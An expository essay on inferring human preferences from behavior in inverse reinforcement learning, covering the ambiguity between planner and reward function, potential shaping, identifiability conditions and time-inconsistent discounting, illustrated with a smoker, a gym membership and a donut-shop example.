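The argument depends on the language used to describe the pairs. One could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if none of the operations in the argument lengthens the shortest description by more than $c$. Ordinary programming languages probably qualify with a fairly small $c$, since negating something or finding a maximum takes a line or so. For such languages, they prove that the description lengths of the degenerate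 pairs are within $c$ of the shortest possible, and that the sign-flipped pair's is within $c$ of the sensible pair's.

The theorems do not prove that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, which is a conjecture. A pair 20 bits longer than the simplest is about a million times less probable, so if the sensible pair were the simplest, the prior could make it far more probable than the others and the theorems would still be true. One of the conference reviewers of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) raised a similar worry about an earlier draft, noting that the constant might be large and that the draft assumed the key claim about complexity without justifying it. The reviewer expected the conclusion to hold anyway, and found the explanation in the reply convincing.

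Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture by arguing that a sensible decomposition must describe human error in great detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to include the strength of this effect for every person and product. The degenerate pairs need no such detail because they treat either all behavior as mistaken or none of it. The policy doesn't seem to supply the detail, because people who see the same behavior judge it differently. Americans and Indians explained the same acts in systematically different ways. Participants in a study of a well-known puzzle about gambles disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, people have looked for a simple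 method of separating preferences from mistakes for a very long time and haven't found one.

The conjecture is true for the smoker in the table, because "Smoke if there is a cue" describes her policy completely, and the sensible reading has to add which action she prefers. A real person's policy has no such short description. It comes from a brain, and its shortest description might include the motives and biases that produced it, much as the shortest description of a century of tide tables uses the motions of the moon and sun. The degenerate pairs would then contain the sensible pair and be slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the sensible pair is complicated, but not that the policy has a shorter description without it. I think the conjecture is still more likely true than false, mainly because the shortest description of a brain may not divide into a planner and a reward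 function.

But even if the conjecture is false, the sign-flipped reading is still a problem. In the table, it differs from the sensible reading by having "worse" in place of "better" and the plus and minus swapped. The two descriptions are therefore equally long, so we can't use simplicity to tell which is right.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help much. Penalizing slow programs as well as long ones wouldn't count much against the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a combination that uses the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy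 pair in the rest. Engineers who train neural networks use other simplicity penalties, known as regularization. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's essay, notes that the proof doesn't clearly extend to these, though he takes the proof as a sign that they would fail too.

### Speech, source code and everyday judgment

What the smoker says about herself is also behavior, so her survey answers are already part of her policy, and every decomposition has to reproduce them. On the greedy reading, she says she wants to quit because saying so is rewarding. To use her answers as evidence against that reading, the researcher has to assume that she is reporting a preference and not, for example, telling the interviewer what smokers are supposed to say.

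A more promising approach is to look at how a person arrives at a choice, since different processes can produce the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the last two tens, and Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. Maybe she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or maybe she wants Bob, hopes to flatter him by losing, and has concluded from his confidence that he will win. These explanations give her exactly opposite reward functions. If Alice were a program, we could read its code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behavior. But we would first have to establish that a variable labeled "probability of winning" really represents that probability, and we would have to do the same for signals in a brain.

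People read one another's intentions all day, mostly correctly, and they usually agree. For example, nobody thinks that Bernheim and Rangel's American visitors want to be run over. This looks like a counterexample to the theorem, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behavior. This seems right to me, but it doesn't tell us how good those assumptions are. A commenter on Armstrong's essay suggests that they work mainly between people who are fairly similar. The assumptions also vary most in the cases where we most need them. For example, economists looking at the same smokers have disagreed for decades about whether addiction is a mistake.

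### Why more environments don't help

Watching the person in more environments does solve a different problem. When a researcher knows that someone acts optimally, many reward functions may still explain what they do in one environment, but observing them in enough others can rule out most of these. Rawat and Rust say econometrics and IRL share this problem, and both fields approach it by assuming that people maximize expected reward. The ambiguity in this section arises when researchers drop that assumption.

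Suppose the researcher raises the price of cigarettes, and the smoker now abstains even with a lighter on the table. On the sensible reading, the higher price outweighs the pull of the cue. On the greedy reading, she simply prefers to abstain at the new price. On the sign-flipped reading, the higher price stops the cue from working, so she goes back to doing the opposite of what she wants. A new environment only adds states to the policy, and a planner that returns the enlarged policy for every reward function still fits her behavior. The experiment can rule out a particular pair of planner and reward function that predicted she would keep smoking, but any such pair can be made to fit again by changing only the planner.

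### Normative assumptions

The researcher needs a *normative assumption* about which part of the process behind behavior counts as the person's preference. Behavior alone cannot test this assumption. For example, counting cigarettes can test whether cues make a person more likely to smoke, but it cannot test the normative assumption that the cigarettes she smokes around cues are mistakes.

One modest assumption is that people do better by their own reward function than they would by choosing at random. This excludes the negated greedy reading, on which the smoker always gets the worst result, and the indifferent reading, on which she has nothing to do well at. How well she does on the other readings depends on how often she meets a cue. If cues are present on 20% of occasions, she chooses correctly 80% of the time on the sensible reading and 20% on the sign-flipped one. If cues are present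 on 80% of occasions, those figures are reversed. On the greedy reading, she chooses correctly 100% of the time in both cases. A commenter on Armstrong's essay defends constraints of this kind with the example of someone who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves. Armstrong replies that each constraint removes some bad reward functions but leaves very many others.

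We could also assume that a cue doesn't change how good a cigarette is for her. This would exclude the greedy reading and its negation, because their rewards depend on the cue. But the assumption is false if she enjoys smoking more with friends.

A researcher could also assume that the person sincerely reports her preferences when she is calm. Since she usually says that she wants to quit, this favors the sensible reading over the one that reverses her preferences. The assumption would give the wrong answer for someone who says she wants to quit only because she has learned to feel guilty.

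Boltzmann rationality is also a normative assumption, since it treats every departure from the best action as random error. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it too strong and simplicity too weak. They hope that a small set of assumptions between the two will be enough to learn the rest from data, perhaps with a partly learned planner.

Even in simple cases, what an observer can learn from behavior depends on what they assume about the person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying different kinds of films. If the observer assumes only that the viewer's average loss from poor choices shrinks toward zero, they can learn which option is best but have no guarantee of learning how much better it is. If they assume instead that the viewer follows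 the Boltzmann rule with steadily improving estimates, they can also infer the sizes of the rewards, apart from their overall level, from how often the viewer chooses each option.

Researchers usually build their assumptions about which behavior counts as error into the form of the model. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) use language models' choices in three games about shared resources and public goods to infer what those models value. Their utility function covers a player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. A separate part covers imperfect choice, including discounting, looking only one step ahead, repeating earlier actions and occasional lapses. Models fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others, which is good evidence for the two parts together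 but weaker evidence for where to draw the line between them. If a language model keeps repeating a generous action, Abels and colleagues can attribute this to habit because they treat repetition as an error, but a utility function that rewarded consistency could make the same predictions.

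## What stays ambiguous when the model of behavior is right

Suppose the researcher knows the correct model of the smoker's behavior, and so doesn't have to guess which parts of that behavior are mistakes. The smoker follows the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$ and discounts the future exponentially, so the passage of time alone doesn't change her plans. The researcher also knows the smoker's discount factor and has unlimited data. The smoker's behavior still doesn't determine her reward function, but it rules out most candidates, and the remaining ones differ from one another in a simple way.

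### The cigarette and the cough

Leave cues aside for now and reduce her life to three states: an evening, a morning with a cough, and a morning without one. Each evening she smokes or abstains. Smoking leads to a cough, abstaining leads to a clear morning, and another evening follows either way. Each step has a discount factor of 0.9. If the cigarette is worth 3.5 to her, the cough is worth −5 and everything else is worth 0, then the advantage of smoking over abstaining is

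$$3.5 + 0.9 \times (-5) = -1$$

and she smokes on 27% of evenings. Other reward functions produce the same 27%:

| Reward for smoking | Reward for a morning with a cough | Advantage of smoking | Evenings on which she smokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | −5 | 3.5 − 4.5 = −1 | 27% |
| −1 | 0 | −1 + 0 = −1 | 27% |
| 8 | −10 | 8 − 9 = −1 | 27% |

We can't tell from her choices whether she enjoys smoking and hates the cough, or mildly dislikes smoking and doesn't mind the cough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider this the fundamental challenge of IRL, because a choice reflects both its immediate reward and the value of the states it leads to, and we can't separate the two by observing the choice.

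The rows of the table differ by *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. Let the reward depend on the next state $s'$ as well as on the state and action, and pick any number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, for each state. The new reward function is

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Setting $\Phi = -5$ for the morning with a cough and 0 for the other states turns the top row into the middle one. Smoking loses $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ and drops to −1, while the morning gains 5 and rises to 0. A potential of +5 gives the bottom row.

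Potential shaping works like a loan. She receives $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on her way into a state and repays $\Phi(s')$ one step later, which is worth exactly as much after discounting. Over a whole lifetime, all the loans cancel except the one for the state she started in:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Since this amount is the same whatever she does, it can't make one course of action better than another.

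Cao and colleagues explain the size of the ambiguity by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves one free number per state, however long the researcher watches.

### What each kind of policy reveals

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define this ambiguity in general terms. If a behavior model $f$ maps two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ to the same policy, so that $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$, then behavior cannot distinguish them. The ambiguity can be described by the set of all transformations of the reward function that leave the policy unchanged. A policy determines the reward function "up to" that set.

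For a Boltzmann-rational policy, the set contains potential shaping, *S′-redistribution*, and combinations of the two. S′-redistribution, a term from *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. If smoking caused a cough only half the time, we could add 2 to the reward for smoking when a cough follows and subtract 2 when none does, and her choices would stay the same.

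A person who always takes the best action reveals much less. If she never smokes, we learn that the advantage of smoking is negative, but the cough could be worth −5 or −500. Skalse and colleagues show that an optimal policy determines the reward function only up to *optimality-preserving transformations*. To construct one, choose any new value $\psi(s)$ for each state, then choose any rewards for which

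$$\mathbb{E}\big[R'(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\psi(s')\big]\le\psi(s)$$

with equality for the optimal actions and no others. The suboptimal actions can fall short by any amount.

So the researcher can use the smoker's slips to estimate how strongly she prefers not to smoke. If she smokes on 27% of evenings, she values smoking 1 unit less than abstaining, and if she smokes on 12%, she values it 2 units less. This estimate depends on the Boltzmann formula being exactly right and on knowing $\beta$.

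### When the ambiguity matters

An assistant that advises the smoker in the same environment can use any row of the table. Skalse and Abate prove that all reward functions compatible with a Boltzmann-rational policy rank all policies in the same order, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. In every row, never smoking beats always smoking by 1 unit an evening.

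Some predictions about new circumstances are also the same under every compatible reward function. A tax that makes each cigarette 1 unit worse for her would lower the advantage of smoking from −1 to −2 in every row, so she would smoke on 12% of evenings. Rawat and Rust point to work in econometrics showing that this holds for important classes of such predictions.

Now suppose a medicine prevents the cough. The same data support three different predictions. She will smoke on 97% of evenings if the cigarette itself is worth 3.5, on almost every evening if it is worth 8, and still on 27% of evenings if it is worth −1.

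Recording the reward for smoking separately for each outcome does not avoid this problem. The 4.5 units that potential shaping subtracted from the cigarette's reward would then apply only to "smoking followed by a cough", and would disappear along with the cough. But she has never smoked and then woken up without a cough, so the data don't constrain the reward for that combination, and S′-redistribution allows it to be any number.

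Even a tiny change in the environment can make a reward function that fits past behavior predict badly. Suppose smoking causes a cough exactly half the time, and a reward function adds 1,000 to the reward for smoking when a cough follows and subtracts 1,000 when it doesn't. On average the two cancel, so this reward function fits her behavior perfectly. If the chance of a cough rises to 51%, they add an average of 20 to the reward for smoking, and the predicted chance that she abstains falls almost to zero. Skalse and Abate prove that for any change in the transition probabilities, the reward functions compatible with the behavior include some that disagree as much as two reward functions can. A change in the discount factor has the same effect, unless actions make no difference to what happens next.

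These are worst cases, and hardly anyone would take the reward function with the thousands seriously, but they would reject it because of a prior belief about what people care about. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the result about small changes in transition probabilities also depends on letting rewards vary with the next state. Ruling out such rewards still leaves the ambiguities in the three rows of the table.

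The ambiguity also matters when someone reads the reward function as a measure of welfare, even if nothing in the environment changes. The rows put her liking for smoking at 3.5, −1 or 8, and how much a cough bothers her at 5, 0 or 10. Even with a perfect record of her choices, a health service couldn't tell how much the cough bothers her or whether she still gets any pleasure from cigarettes.

### How econometrics fixes the missing numbers

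Economists met the same problem in dynamic discrete choice, where the smoker always picks what is best for her, given shocks that the researcher can't see, such as a bad day at work that makes a cigarette more appealing. The usual assumption is that the shocks are independent and follow an extreme value distribution with scale $\sigma$. Her choice probabilities then have the Boltzmann form with $\beta = 1/\sigma$, but $Q$ uses a different value for each future state:

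$$V(s)=\sigma\ln\sum_a\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\sigma\big)$$

This is the value she can expect from her best option before she sees the shocks.

Rawat and Rust show that *maximum causal entropy* IRL, a common version of the method, leads to the same equations without any hidden shocks. Its agent receives a bonus, weighted by $\sigma$, for making their choices less predictable. The two models therefore fit the same data equally well and recover the same rewards. (The Boltzmann rule differs slightly, because it values future states as if the person would make no further slips. For the three-state smoker, this makes no difference to her choices.)

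The models have the same formulas, but the 27% means something different in each. For the economist, those are the evenings when a cigarette really was worth it, so taking her cigarettes away would leave her worse off by $\ln(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.31 units an evening. If the same cigarettes were slips, taking them away would leave her better off by 0.27 units an evening.

To recover $r$, economists have to fix several things in advance. Rust proved results of this kind in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar extended them in 2002. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates Magnac and Thesmar's theorem in IRL terms. If the transition probabilities and discount factor are fixed, any two reward functions that give the same choice probabilities differ only by a potential that depends on the state.

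The researcher has to fix the discount factor because it determines how much the cough counts in the evening. The distribution of the shocks matters because the researcher uses it to convert frequencies into units of reward. With $\sigma = 2$, the same 27% would mean an advantage of −2. The researcher also needs to know what the smoker believes, and usually assumes that her beliefs match the true probabilities. If the smoker underestimates her chance of a cough, the researcher will underestimate how much she minds coughing.

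Finally, the researcher has to fix the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action, to supply the one missing number per state. Researchers often set this reward to zero. In the example, abstaining could be the anchor in the evening. In the morning she has only one available action, so it has to be the anchor, and setting its reward to zero assumes that the cough is harmless. The method then returns the middle row of the table, in which smoking is worth −1. If the top row is correct, this estimate fits her past behavior perfectly, but it predicts that she will smoke on 27% of evenings once she has the medicine, when the right answer is 97%.

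Other normalizations have the same weakness. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) treats fixing the anchor action's reward as a special case of fixing a weighted average of the rewards in each state. Setting the plain average to zero would make smoking worth −0.5, abstaining 0.5 and both mornings 0. Rawat and Rust give an even simpler example of a perfect fit, in which each action's reward is the logarithm of its observed probability. Smoking is then worth −1.31 and abstaining −0.31, but these values contain no information beyond how often she does each.

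Sometimes the anchor is believable. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read serialized fiction and pay for one chapter at a time. The researchers assumed that a reader who gives up on a story gets nothing more from it, then or later, which seems about right. It's harder to find an option like that for the smoker, because even if she abstains tonight, her craving and the condition of her lungs will still affect her tomorrow.

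### Learning from more than one environment

When the behavior model was unknown, watching the smoker in new environments couldn't reveal what she wanted. With a known model, it can. Suppose a second smoker has the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.5, and smokes on 73% of evenings. Writing $a$ for the reward for smoking and $c$ for the reward for a morning with a cough, the two frequencies give

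$$a+0.9c=-1,\qquad a+0.5c=1$$

The only solution is $a=3.5$ and $c=-5$, the top row of the table. The more impatient smoker smokes more because she gives less weight to the cough.

This still leaves something out. The equations compare smoking with abstaining and a cough with no cough, but neither person ever chooses between having an evening and having a morning, so the data can't show how much better one is than the other. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact condition for recovering everything except a constant added to all rewards. Let $T_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$. For two people in the same environment with different discount factors, the condition is

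$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}T_{a_1}-T_{a_2}\\ \vdots\\ T_{a_1}-T_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=|S|-1$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. In other words, switching between actions has to be able to shift the chances of the next states in $|S|-1$ independent ways. The smoker can only shift the chances between two kinds of morning, so the rank is 1 when it should be 2. If she could also stay up and have another evening, the rank would be 2, and her choices would show how evenings compare with mornings.

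If the environments differ as well, the condition becomes

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1$$

The $2|S|$ unknowns are the values of each state to each person. If the condition holds, only their overall level is undetermined. Cao and colleagues had earlier proved an equivalent condition that is harder to check.

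Cues can make it impossible to meet this condition. Rolland and colleagues prove that if some part of the state changes independently of the person's actions and the rest of the state, no number of people or environments is enough. Suppose friends with lighters turn up at random. We could add 5 to the reward for everything the smoker does while they are there, and she would behave as before, because she can't affect whether they come. We may learn from her choices how much a cue changes the appeal of a cigarette relative to abstaining, but not whether she is better off with the cue around.

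The condition is easier to satisfy if the researcher restricts the reward function, for example by assuming that it is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as cigarettes smoked and mornings spent coughing. There are then fewer numbers to recover, but this helps only if the list of features is right. The researcher also doesn't always need a unique reward function. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which data from two environments are enough to find the best policy in a third.

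With limited data, the environments also need to differ enough. Suppose the researcher's estimate of one smoker's log-odds is off by 0.1. If the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, this error changes the estimated reward for a cough by 0.25. If they are 0.9 and 0.88, it changes the estimate by 5, which is as large as the cough's reward itself. Both pairs satisfy the mathematical condition, but the second would be nearly useless in practice.

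### Reporting all the rewards that fit

Some recent methods keep the whole set of compatible reward functions, called the *feasible reward set*, instead of using a normalization to pick one at the start. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for several people who share a goal but pursue it imperfectly. They take as given an upper limit on how far each person's behavior falls short of the best possible, and keep the reward functions that respect every limit. They don't assume the Boltzmann formula.

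In the smoking example, suppose the smoker loses at most 0.27 units an evening on average through bad choices. If she smokes on 27% of evenings, the advantage of smoking could be anywhere between −1 and about 0.37, so she might prefer to smoke. Suppose she also has a friend with the same preferences who never smokes and loses at most 0.1 units an evening. If smoking were better by more than 0.1, the friend would lose more than that limit by abstaining, so the range shrinks to between −1 and 0.1.

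Kim and colleagues prove that adding people never enlarges the set, and that the set must shrink if a new person has a low enough limit and does enough things that nobody in the data has done before. With enough variety, the set can come close to the one a perfect demonstrator would give, even if nobody in the data is nearly perfect. But a reward function that gives everything the same value always remains in the set, because no action is a mistake under it. Kim and colleagues therefore take further steps to reduce the ambiguity before using the rewards to train a system.

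The limits also have to be correct, since a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward function. A supervisor might supply a reasonable limit for a robot operator. For the smoker, someone would have to say how much she loses by smoking, which is most of what the researcher wanted to find out.

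## Inferring preferences from time-inconsistent choices

Until now, the smoker has discounted the future exponentially, so a plan she makes on Sunday still looks right to her on Monday. But many people change their minds by then. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) repeats an example from Richard Thaler, in which people who would rather have one apple today than two tomorrow usually choose two apples in a year and a day over one in a year. When people change their minds like this, a researcher can sometimes learn more from what they planned to do than from what they did.

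### How a preference reverses

A *discount function* $d(t)$ gives the weight of a reward that is $t$ steps away. For an exponential discounter, $d(t)=\gamma^t$. Psychologists often find that a *hyperbolic* function fits people better:

$$d(t)=\frac{1}{1+kt}$$

A larger $k$ means more impatience. Evans and colleagues use the example of \$100 now or \$110 tomorrow. With $k=1$ and time in days, tomorrow's \$110 counts as 55, so the person takes the \$100. If the same two payments are 30 and 31 days away, they count as $100/31\approx 3.23$ and $110/32\approx 3.44$, and the person prefers to wait. They prefer to wait whenever

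$$\frac{110}{1+(t+1)}>\frac{100}{1+t}$$

which means whenever the smaller payment is more than nine days away. After that they want the \$100. An exponential discounter never switches, because $\gamma^t$ appears on both sides and cancels.

Economists more often use *quasi-hyperbolic* discounting, which *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) traces to work by David Laibson in 1997 and by Phelps and Pollak in 1968:

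$$d(0)=1,\qquad d(t)=b\,\delta^t\ \text{ for } t\ge 1$$

$\delta$ is an ordinary discount factor, and $b$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of everything that isn't immediate. (Economists usually write $\beta$ for $b$, but $\beta$ already stands for the rationality parameter.) Suppose that a cigarette is worth 3.5 to the smoker and the cough next morning is worth −5, with $\delta=0.9$ and $b=0.6$. A day ahead, $b$ applies to both, so she compares 3.5 with $0.9\times 5=4.5$ and plans to abstain. In the evening, $b$ applies only to the cough. Smoking is then better by $3.5-0.6\times 0.9\times 5=0.8$, and under the Boltzmann rule with $\beta=1$ she smokes on 69% of evenings. Unlike the person waiting for \$110, she changes her mind only when she can smoke immediately.

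Hyperbolic discounting isn't necessarily a mistake. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) mentions a common explanation, in which a delayed reward has a constant risk of disappearing and the person doesn't know how large the risk is. Averaging over the possible risks can produce exactly the hyperbolic curve. But this doesn't explain the reversal, because someone whose \$100 is still there after 30 days has learned that the risk is probably small, so they should be happy to wait one more day.

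### The gym membership

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give an example with $d(t)=1/(1+t)$. A person can buy a gym membership, which is worth −1, or go home, which is worth 0. After buying it, they can exercise, which is worth −16, or go home. If they exercise, they enjoy the benefits one step later, and these are worth 30. At the start, the whole plan is worth

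$$-1-\frac{16}{2}+\frac{30}{3}=1$$

so it beats going home. Once the person has bought the membership, however, the exercise is immediate, and it is worth

$$-16+\frac{30}{2}=-1$$

Going home is now better. What the person does overall depends on how they deal with this change of mind, and Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent:

| Agent | How the agent chooses | What the agent does | Value seen from the start |
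|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Sticks to the plan that looked best at the start | Buys the membership and exercises | +1 |
| Naive | Makes the best plan afresh at each step and expects to keep to it | Buys the membership and goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Predicts their own later choices correctly and takes the best step given those | Goes home without buying | 0 |

With exponential discounting, all three would do the same thing. Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that no other kind of discounting guarantees consistent plans.

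The naive agent's value for an action shows where the three differ:

$$Q^{N}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(s,a,s')+\max_{\pi}V^{\pi,1}(s')\Big]$$

$V^{\pi,1}(s')$ is the value of following policy $\pi$ from the next state, with discounting starting one step in. The maximum represents the naive agent's belief that they will carry out whatever plan looks best now. For a sophisticated agent, the value of what they will actually do replaces the maximum. For a resolute agent, discounting runs from when the plan began, so the 1 becomes $t+1$ after $t$ steps.

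A resolute agent is hard to study because they may act differently in the same situation. Suppose they can have 2 now or 3 one step later. If they plan at that moment, the smaller reward is worth 2 and the larger is worth $3/2$, so they take the smaller one. If they planned two steps earlier, the smaller reward was worth $2/3$ and the larger $3/4$, so they wait. To infer their preferences from the choice, a researcher would have to know when they made the plan.

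Adding Boltzmann noise with $\beta=1$ turns the values into frequencies. The naive agent buys a membership 73% of the time and exercises 27% of the time once it has one. The sophisticated agent buys a membership 27% of the time.

### The cafe and the donut store

Evans and colleagues put naive and sophisticated agents on a small street map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain, and infer what the agents like from where they walk. They write each agent as a *probabilistic program*, which makes random choices. Software can then work backward from those choices to their likely causes.

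The program has two functions that call each other. One chooses an action by the Boltzmann rule, according to expected utility. The other calculates that expected utility:

$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,t}[a]=\frac{1}{1+kt}\,U(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{s',t+1}[a']\big]$$

Here $t$ is how far in the future the action lies, and $a'$ is the agent's next action. To find $a'$, the second function calls the first, so the agent plans by simulating its own later choices. The two types of agent differ only in the delay they use when simulating the next choice. A naive agent uses $t+1$, which evaluates the options as they look now, while a sophisticated agent uses 0, which evaluates them as they will look when the time comes.

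The researcher then proceeds as in Bayesian IRL, but infers the agent's utilities, beliefs, discount strength $k$, noise level and type together. The type can be naive, sophisticated or non-discounting. Evans and colleagues use uniform priors over limited ranges and try every combination on a grid.

The first agent, Alice, takes the shortest route to the cafe, which passes a donut store, where she stops and eats donuts. This makes little sense if she wanted donuts all along, because the store's other branch was closer to where she started. The second agent, Beth, takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donut store.

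A made-up example shows how much these walks reveal. Suppose a donut is worth 5 immediately, and a meal at the cafe is worth $C$ one step after arrival. The nearer donut store is 2 steps from the start and the other is 3. The cafe is 4 steps away by the direct route and 6 by the detour. Let $k=1$, and ignore noise and the effort of walking.

If Alice is naive, she sets off for the cafe only if $C/6>5/3$, so $C$ must be above 10. At the door of the donut store she compares 5 now with $C/3$, and she gives in only if $C$ is below 15. So she likes the cafe better than the donut store, but not by enough to resist the donuts. If Beth is sophisticated, she takes the detour only if $C/8>5/3$, so $C$ must be above about 13.3. $C$ must also be below 15, since otherwise she could walk past the donut store without going in and save two steps. Her detour is therefore evidence that she prefers the cafe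 and that she expects to be tempted.

The method also allows for other explanations. Alice's and Beth's choices could be very noisy. If the noodle shop is closed, Beth may have gone that way because she wanted noodles and didn't know it was closed. The more strongly she believed it was open, the better this explanation fits with a high utility for noodles.

In a third example, the same agent goes out three times, eating at the donut store twice and at the cafe once. A road is closed on one of the visits, and someone who expects to give in and has no detour available may as well go straight to the nearest donut store. The visit to the cafe follows Beth's long route. The model gives a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) that the agent prefers the cafe, and a higher one if the prior probability of high noise is lower. A model without time inconsistency yields the inference that the agent prefers donuts,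 and can explain the detour only as noise.

A probability of 0.59 is a weak basis for action, but it supports the opposite conclusion from a count of visits. It also depends on what "prefers" means. Evans and colleagues compare utilities before discounting, so they don't count the pull of a nearby donut as part of the preference.

The method also assumes that a person's policy stays fixed over time, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out. A diner who gives in a few times and then learns to take the detour would change from naive to sophisticated, but the model allows only one type per person.

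### How people explain the same walks

Evans and colleagues tested their method against human judgment. In their first experiment, 120 people were split into two groups, one shown Alice's route and the other Beth's. Each route followed two earlier outings on which the agent had seemed to prefer the cafe. Participants rated four explanations from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation scored highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation scored highest for Beth's, ahead of explanations such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk.

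These participants already had evidence that the agent liked the cafe, which made temptation an obvious explanation. Participants in the second experiment had no such background and wrote their own explanations, 31 people for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. They gave false beliefs and ordinary preferences as explanations more often than temptation. Alice might not have known about the nearer donut store, or might have liked the other branch more. The model also ranked these explanations above temptation, because temptation produces these routes only within a narrow range of utilities (in the made-up example, Beth's detour needs $C$ to be between 13.3 and 15). Evans and colleagues report that people and the model agreed on the three leading explanations, but this wasn't a demanding test, since there were only four categories and the fourth was "other".

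In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three outings, and 54% of them inferred that the agent preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 59%. They report a margin of error of 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. If each person gave one yes-or-no answer, the usual 95% margin for 50 people would be about 14 points.

The experiments provide reasonable evidence that people use temptation and foresight to explain behavior, but much weaker evidence that people infer the same preferences as the model. Evans and colleagues want future work to find standards other than human judgment.

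### Why a planner can't just remove the bias

In slides about this work, Evans and colleagues say that inferring people's biases together with their preferences could help them overcome the biases. The natural way is to infer a person's reward function, replace their discount function with a more patient one, and work out what they should do. Skalse and Abate prove that the person's choices don't contain enough information for this, even if the researcher has unlimited data and knows exactly how the person discounts.

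The gym example shows why. Here are its original rewards next to a second set:

| | Original rewards | Rival rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 19 |
| Exercising | −16 | −56 |
| Going home after buying | 0 | −40 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 30 |
| Going home without buying | 0 | 0 |
| **Whole plan at the start, with hyperbolic discounting** | 1 | 1 |
| **Advantage of exercising over going home, after buying** | −1 | −1 |
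| **Whole plan without discounting** | 13 | −7 |

Both sets of rewards produce the same choices, at the same frequencies, whether the person is resolute, naive or sophisticated. But a planner who removes the discounting would send the person to the gym under the original rewards and tell them not to join under the rival ones.

The rival rewards work like the loans in potential shaping. The person gets an extra 20 for buying the membership and loses 40 one step later, whatever they do. Because they give the next step half weight, the gain and the loss cancel out for them, while a patient planner would count a net loss of 20.

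In general terms, let $f_{d_1}$ turn a reward function into the policy of a resolute, naive or sophisticated agent who has discount function $d_1$ and Boltzmann noise. Let $g_{d_2}$ do the same for an agent of any of these types with discount function $d_2$. If $d_1(1)\neq d_2(1)$, then for every reward function $R_1$ there is another, $R_2$, such that

$$f_{d_1}(R_1)=f_{d_1}(R_2)\qquad\text{but}\qquad g_{d_2}(R_1)\neq g_{d_2}(R_2)$$

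The observed person would behave the same way under $R_1$ and $R_2$, but not if they had the other discount function. If $d_2$ is exponential, one can also choose $R_2$ so that the best policy changes, as in the gym example.

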